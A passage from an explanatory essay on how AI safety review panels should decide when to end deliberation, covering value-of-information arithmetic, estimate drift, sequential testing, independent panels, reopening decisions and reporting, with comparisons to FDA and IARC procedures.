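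The three companies' decision procedures don't specify a number of rounds or a required level of agreement. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who accept the risk can also end the review, and they run businesses that earn money from releases. OpenAI has a good reason to rule out filibusters, since a group that could deliberate forever could block a decision without ever having to justify doing so. But the same rule allows an executive to end the review when the risk estimate happens to be low.

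In *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more detailed advice on ending a discussion. It recommends that the chair draw out every member's views before the vote, so that nobody hears an important point only after voting. Members should then vote simultaneously, because people who vote in turn may follow those before them. The discussion may still have moved everyone in the same direction before the vote. The chair or the FDA official at the meeting can reword the question and hold a second vote.

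These committees only advise the FDA, which can reject their advice or choose not to consult them. The agency went against them in three of seven cases in 2025, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024 (McKenzie, 2026, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). The share of approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*.

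IARC's cancer panels, whose classifications Lacombe and colleagues used to test Gemini, have more power. Their scientists make the final classification themselves, and governments decide what to do about it. According to IARC's *Preamble* (2019), a panel meets for about eight days, first in specialist subgroups and then all together. It aims for consensus, which IARC defines as broad agreement that need not be unanimous, and the chair may poll members if consensus isn't apparent. The schedule limits how long the panel can deliberate, but the chair has some influence over how much agreement is enough.

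### When another round is worth its cost

The value of information is how much a decision-maker can expect to reduce the loss from a decision by learning something first. Suppose that releasing a harmful system causes a loss of 100, withholding a safe one causes a loss of 10, and the right decision causes no loss. If the risk estimate is p, the expected loss is 100p from releasing the system and 10(1 − p) from withholding it. These are equal when p = 10/110, or about 9.1%, so the panel should withhold the system if its estimate is higher.

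| Risk estimate | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of withholding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 9.6 | Release |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | Withhold |
| 16% | 16 | 8.4 | Withhold |
| 34% | 34 | 6.6 | Withhold |
| 40% | 40 | 6 | Withhold |
| 46% | 46 | 5.4 | Withhold |

At a risk estimate of 10%, the panel would withhold the system, at an expected cost of 9. Suppose another round would move the estimate to 4% or 16% with equal chance. At 4% the panel would release the system, at an expected cost of 4, and at 16% it would withhold it, at an expected cost of 8.4. The average is 6.2, so the round would reduce the expected cost by 2.8. The round is worth holding if the members' time, any tests and the delay cost less than that.

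If a panel's risk estimate is 40%, another round that would move it to 34% or 46% has no benefit, because the panel would withhold the system either way and the average loss would still be 6. This is true even if the members disagree. For example, reviewers who estimate 20%, 40% and 60% would all withhold the system. A rule that ends the review when members agree would keep these reviewers deliberating, but it would stop a panel whose members all said 10%, even though that panel may have more to gain from another round.

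A panel at 40% might still have a reason to continue if it could get stronger evidence. A test equally likely to move the estimate to 4% or 76% would also save 2.8. Evidence can save at most the whole expected cost of the current choice, because a panel that knew the truth would never make a costly mistake. That maximum is 9 at an estimate of 10% and 6 at 40%. If the next round costs more than the maximum, the panel can stop without forecasting the round's results.

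Looking only one round ahead can make a panel stop too early. Suppose the estimate is 20%, and the next round would move it to 14% or 26%. Neither result would change the decision, so the round seems worthless. But if the estimate fell to 14%, a second round could move it to either 4% or 24%, and would save 2.8. The panel has a 50% chance of reaching 14% and would run the second round only in that case, so the plan saves 1.4 and takes one and a half rounds on average. It is worthwhile if the burden of each round is less than about 0.93 on the same scale. The panel should compare whole plans for gathering evidence, at least when one test determines which other tests are useful.

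The losses from a catastrophe or a delayed product are hard to quantify, and the answer depends on them. If the loss from the harm is set at 100,000 instead of 100, the limit falls from 9.1% to about 0.01%. However, any panel with a limit has already compared these losses implicitly. A limit of 1% implies that releasing a harmful system is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one. The panel can use that ratio to check whether any plausible result of the next round would move its estimate across the limit. If no result in any plan it has the resources to carry out would do so, it can stop without quantifying the losses exactly.

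### Why the movement has to come from evidence

The saving of 2.8 depends on the new estimates being right. About 4% of the systems the panel rates at 4% must be harmful, for example. Suppose instead that the round contains no evidence and the estimate moves to 4% or 16% at random. The true risk is 10% in both cases. If the panel releases the system at 4%, the expected cost is 10, not 4. If it withholds the system at 16%, the expected cost is 9. The average is 9.5, compared with 9 if the panel had stopped, so the round makes the decision worse even ignoring the time it took.

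The rule also fails when estimates drift in one direction. If discussion lowers the estimate from 10% to 7% without new evidence, the panel will release the system and believe it has reduced the expected cost from 9 to 7, when the cost has actually risen to 10. A panel that has drifted to 2% will also undervalue further tests. It will think perfect information could save at most 2, when the true figure is 10, so it will turn down a decisive test that costs 3.

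A panel can catch some of these errors by writing down, before each round, what evidence it expects, the possible results and the estimate it would give after each. By the martingale rule, the average of these estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, should equal the current estimate. If members now estimate 10% but expect to move to 4% or 12% with equal probability, the average is 8%, so their estimates are inconsistent. They may have overlooked a reason to give a lower estimate now. But if they expect a lower estimate because discussion usually lowers their numbers, they should distrust the later figure instead of adopting it early.

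A first discussion can supply evidence without a new experiment, such as when one member has read a document the others haven't or someone finds a mistake in a calculation. Copies of a forecasting model improved after one exchange for this reason. Once members have shared what they know, though, a further round should have a stated purpose, such as reading the results of a particular test.

OpenAI's further testing of its Astra model is an example of a review round with a purpose. OpenAI had judged that the model might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, so it gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations. It concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model did meet the threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The extra work changed what OpenAI had to do, while more discussion of the original results might only have changed people's confidence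 in them.

People can be poor at forecasting the value of a round, as some of the experts in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk were. A panel that relies on such forecasts will sometimes stop just before learning something important. This is a reason to treat the calculation as a check on proposals for more discussion, and to spend some of the testing budget on open-ended attempts to break the system, which could reveal evidence that members didn't expect.

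### Repeated looks at data

Medical researchers have methods for checking results repeatedly without increasing the rate of false positives. If a treatment has no effect and researchers test the data once at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 5% chance of a false positive. If they test at that level five times, at equal intervals, and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each look includes the data from earlier ones.

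In a **group-sequential trial**, researchers plan in advance when to look at the data, and they require stronger evidence at each look than a single test would need, so that the total chance of a false positive stays at 5%. Stuart Pocock's 1977 design uses the same threshold at every look, a p-value below about 0.016 if there are five. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 design makes early stopping much harder, requiring a p-value of about 0.000005 at the first of five looks but only 0.041 at the last. Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed in 1983 that researchers can also change the number and timing of looks, provided they decide beforehand how quickly to use up the 5% and don't base the change on the results so far.

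**Anytime-valid inference** lets researchers check the results after every observation and stop whenever they like. Suppose a company says that attackers get past a safeguard in at most 10% of attempts, and a tester suspects that the rate is 30%. The tester starts with a score of 1. Each successful attack multiplies the score by 0.30/0.10 = 3, and each blocked attack multiplies it by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. If the true rate is 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × (0.70/0.90) = 1, so the score is a martingale. If the true rate is lower, the score tends to fall.

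Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a score of this kind, which starts at 1 and can't go below zero, has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The same reasoning limits how often a coherent reviewer can raise their own estimate. The tester can therefore reject the company's figure as soon as the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of doing so wrongly. Three successes and one blocked attack in the first four attempts would be enough, since 27 × 0.78 is about 21. A tester who can stop at any time usually needs more data than one who runs a test with a well-chosen fixed size.

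A panel can apply these methods to the tests it commissions but not to its members' opinions, because the tester knows how often attacks should succeed if the company is right, while nobody knows how a panel's estimate should move from round to round if a system is safe. Each attack also has to supply new information. If the tester counted one successful attack three times, the score would reach 27 and the guarantee would fail. A reviewer who treats a restated argument as new makes the same mistake.

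A panel that knows how large the random noise is can guard against it with a stricter threshold. The readings of the reviewer described earlier varied around 10% with a standard deviation of 4 points. To keep the chance of a misleading low result over five independent readings to at most 5%, the panel would have to require a reading below about 0.7%. But this correction would fail if all the readings drifted down together. To correct for drift, the panel would need records of many similar discussions with known outcomes, which are scarce for rare harms.

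### What to settle before anyone speaks

Because statistical corrections can't remove drift, the panel needs rules that limit it or make it visible. The quickest, which takes only a few minutes, is to collect private estimates before and after the discussion, as in the IDEA protocol. But members who haven't heard all the evidence may become attached to a poor first estimate. They can abandon it more easily if their colleagues haven't seen it, but this privacy also makes them less accountable. The FDA advises against secret ballots because people should be able to connect each opinion with the expert who holds it. A panel can meet both needs by collecting estimates privately and adding members' names to the record when the review ends.

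A fixed number of rounds prevents a chair from prolonging a review until a convenient result appears. The evidence on discussion suggests a small number, such as one exchange of estimates and reasons followed by a private revision. The panel could also have a set number of further rounds, each to consider a named piece of evidence. A cap could cut off findings that take longer to reach, as it would have for the Dutch emergency physicians, so a panel should report unfinished items as unresolved and never count them as approved. It should also set separate limits for discussion and testing, so that a slow laboratory doesn't use up the time for discussion.

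The panel can stop before the cap if no evidence it could feasibly gather would change its decision, but it has to apply this test to good and bad news alike. Otherwise it may accept the first reassuring estimate and question every alarming one, which is the one-sided rule that led to approval in about 95% of reviews. The release limit already accounts for the difference in harm between a wrong approval and a wrong rejection, which is why it is 9.1% in the example and not 50%. The panel therefore doesn't need to account for that difference again by treating good and bad news differently.

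The same rule can justify spending more time on one result than on the other. At an estimate of 4%, perfect information could save at most 4, the expected cost of releasing the system. At 16%, it could save up to 8.4, the expected cost of withholding it. A company that asks for another test after an alarming result may therefore have a legitimate reason. It should be able to show that the same calculation would have led it to test again after a reassuring result of equal uncertainty. The easiest way to do this is to write the calculation down before seeing either result.

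### Running separate panels

If two or more panels receive the same documents and don't communicate, the gap between their estimates gives a rough idea of how much the estimates depended on who spoke first or which argument gained support. A single panel's history can't show this. Averaging the panels' estimates also reduces errors that are independent from panel to panel, and using four panels would halve the typical size of those errors. A control group that answers twice without discussion would help measure how much estimates change on a second answer alone.

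Separate panels multiply the cost, and there may not be enough specialists to fill them. Dividing the specialists can also separate facts that need to be considered together. If one panel knows about a weakness in the safeguards and another knows that criminals have started looking for it, neither will see the full danger. After their first estimates, the panels could exchange documents and factual corrections without sharing their numbers, but any shared argument makes them less independent.

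Agreement between panels is also weak evidence if they share blind spots. Four panels built from copies of one language model might all drift the same way. Different models, or a mixture of people and models, would make a better check. For routine decisions, a second panel probably isn't worth the money. It makes most sense when the first panel's estimate is close to the limit and a wrong decision would be very expensive, because an error in the first estimate is then most likely to matter. The organisation should decide in advance how close to the limit an estimate must be to call for a second panel, and apply the same rule to estimates on both sides of the limit.

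### Reopening a decision

A company whose system fails a review has a reason to ask for another. If random variation gives an unsafe system a 20% chance of passing each review, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent reviews. Reviews may also become more frequent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. More reviews would give people more chances to notice a danger, but would also make it more likely that an unsafe system passes at least one by luck.

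Requiring new evidence before reopening a case reduces this problem. IARC will re-evaluate a substance if new evidence warrants it, and the new panel then considers everything known about it, including the older studies. Google DeepMind similarly sends a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, back for review after material updates to the case.

A strict version of this rule would leave some mistakes uncorrected, because someone might notice an arithmetic error, or an important argument that the first panel missed, in documents that everyone has already read. A demonstrated error should therefore count as new evidence, but a mere request to look again should not. The company may also control which evidence exists, and it could run ten tests but submit only the two that went well. When IARC considers unpublished studies of regulated products, it requires enough public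 information for the panel to check for selective reporting. An AI panel could ask for a list of planned tests in advance and all of their results afterwards, although this would slow down researchers who have good reasons to change their plans.

### Reporting the whole path

If a panel reports only its final estimate, readers can't see how it got there. An estimate that fell from 30% to 8% leads to the same decision under a 9.1% limit as one that stayed near 8%, but readers should ask what caused the fall. The record should show every private estimate, when each piece of evidence arrived, and who ended the discussion. If an executive closes a review early, the record will show the estimate at that moment and what the panel still wanted to find out.

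IARC, by contrast, doesn't release its drafts, because they could give an "incomplete and possibly misleading impression" of the consensus its scientists reach. Members may also be less willing to try out an idea or admit a mistake if outsiders will read every change of mind. And a decision-maker who sees every successive estimate can choose the one they like best, just as a chair can pick the lowest one from the minutes.

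These objections are stronger against publishing the path than against keeping it. A panel could give the full record to the board and outside reviewers, and publish a summary with the first and last estimates. The rules should specify before the review which estimate counts, such as the median of the final private estimates, so that no one can choose a favourite afterwards. People could then use the earlier estimates to question the result but not to replace it.

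### When the rounds run out

Some panels will use all their rounds and still have members on both sides of the limit. They could vote, but a narrow vote would hide that a small change in membership might have reversed the result. The panel can instead refer the decision to someone else and report its uncertainty, its estimates and the evidence that would change them. Referral works only if the panel uses it selectively, which the conformal system failed to do on law questions.

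The higher body may also be less suitable than the panel. It usually has less time and less technical knowledge, and at OpenAI and Anthropic, executives with a stake in the release make the decision after expert review. Sending unresolved cases to a board committee or an outside body would reduce that conflict of interest, but the new reviewers would need time to learn the case. A company can set a deadline for this work, as Anthropic did with its 30-day request to external reviewers.

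Whether the company can release the system while the referral is pending matters as much as who receives the case. If it can, people who favour release can get their way by delaying the decision, and if it can't, sceptics can do the same. Withholding the system is the better default when the harm would be severe and irreversible, because a delayed system can still be released later. To discourage stalling, the higher body should have its own deadline, and members who want more time should have to name the evidence they are waiting for.
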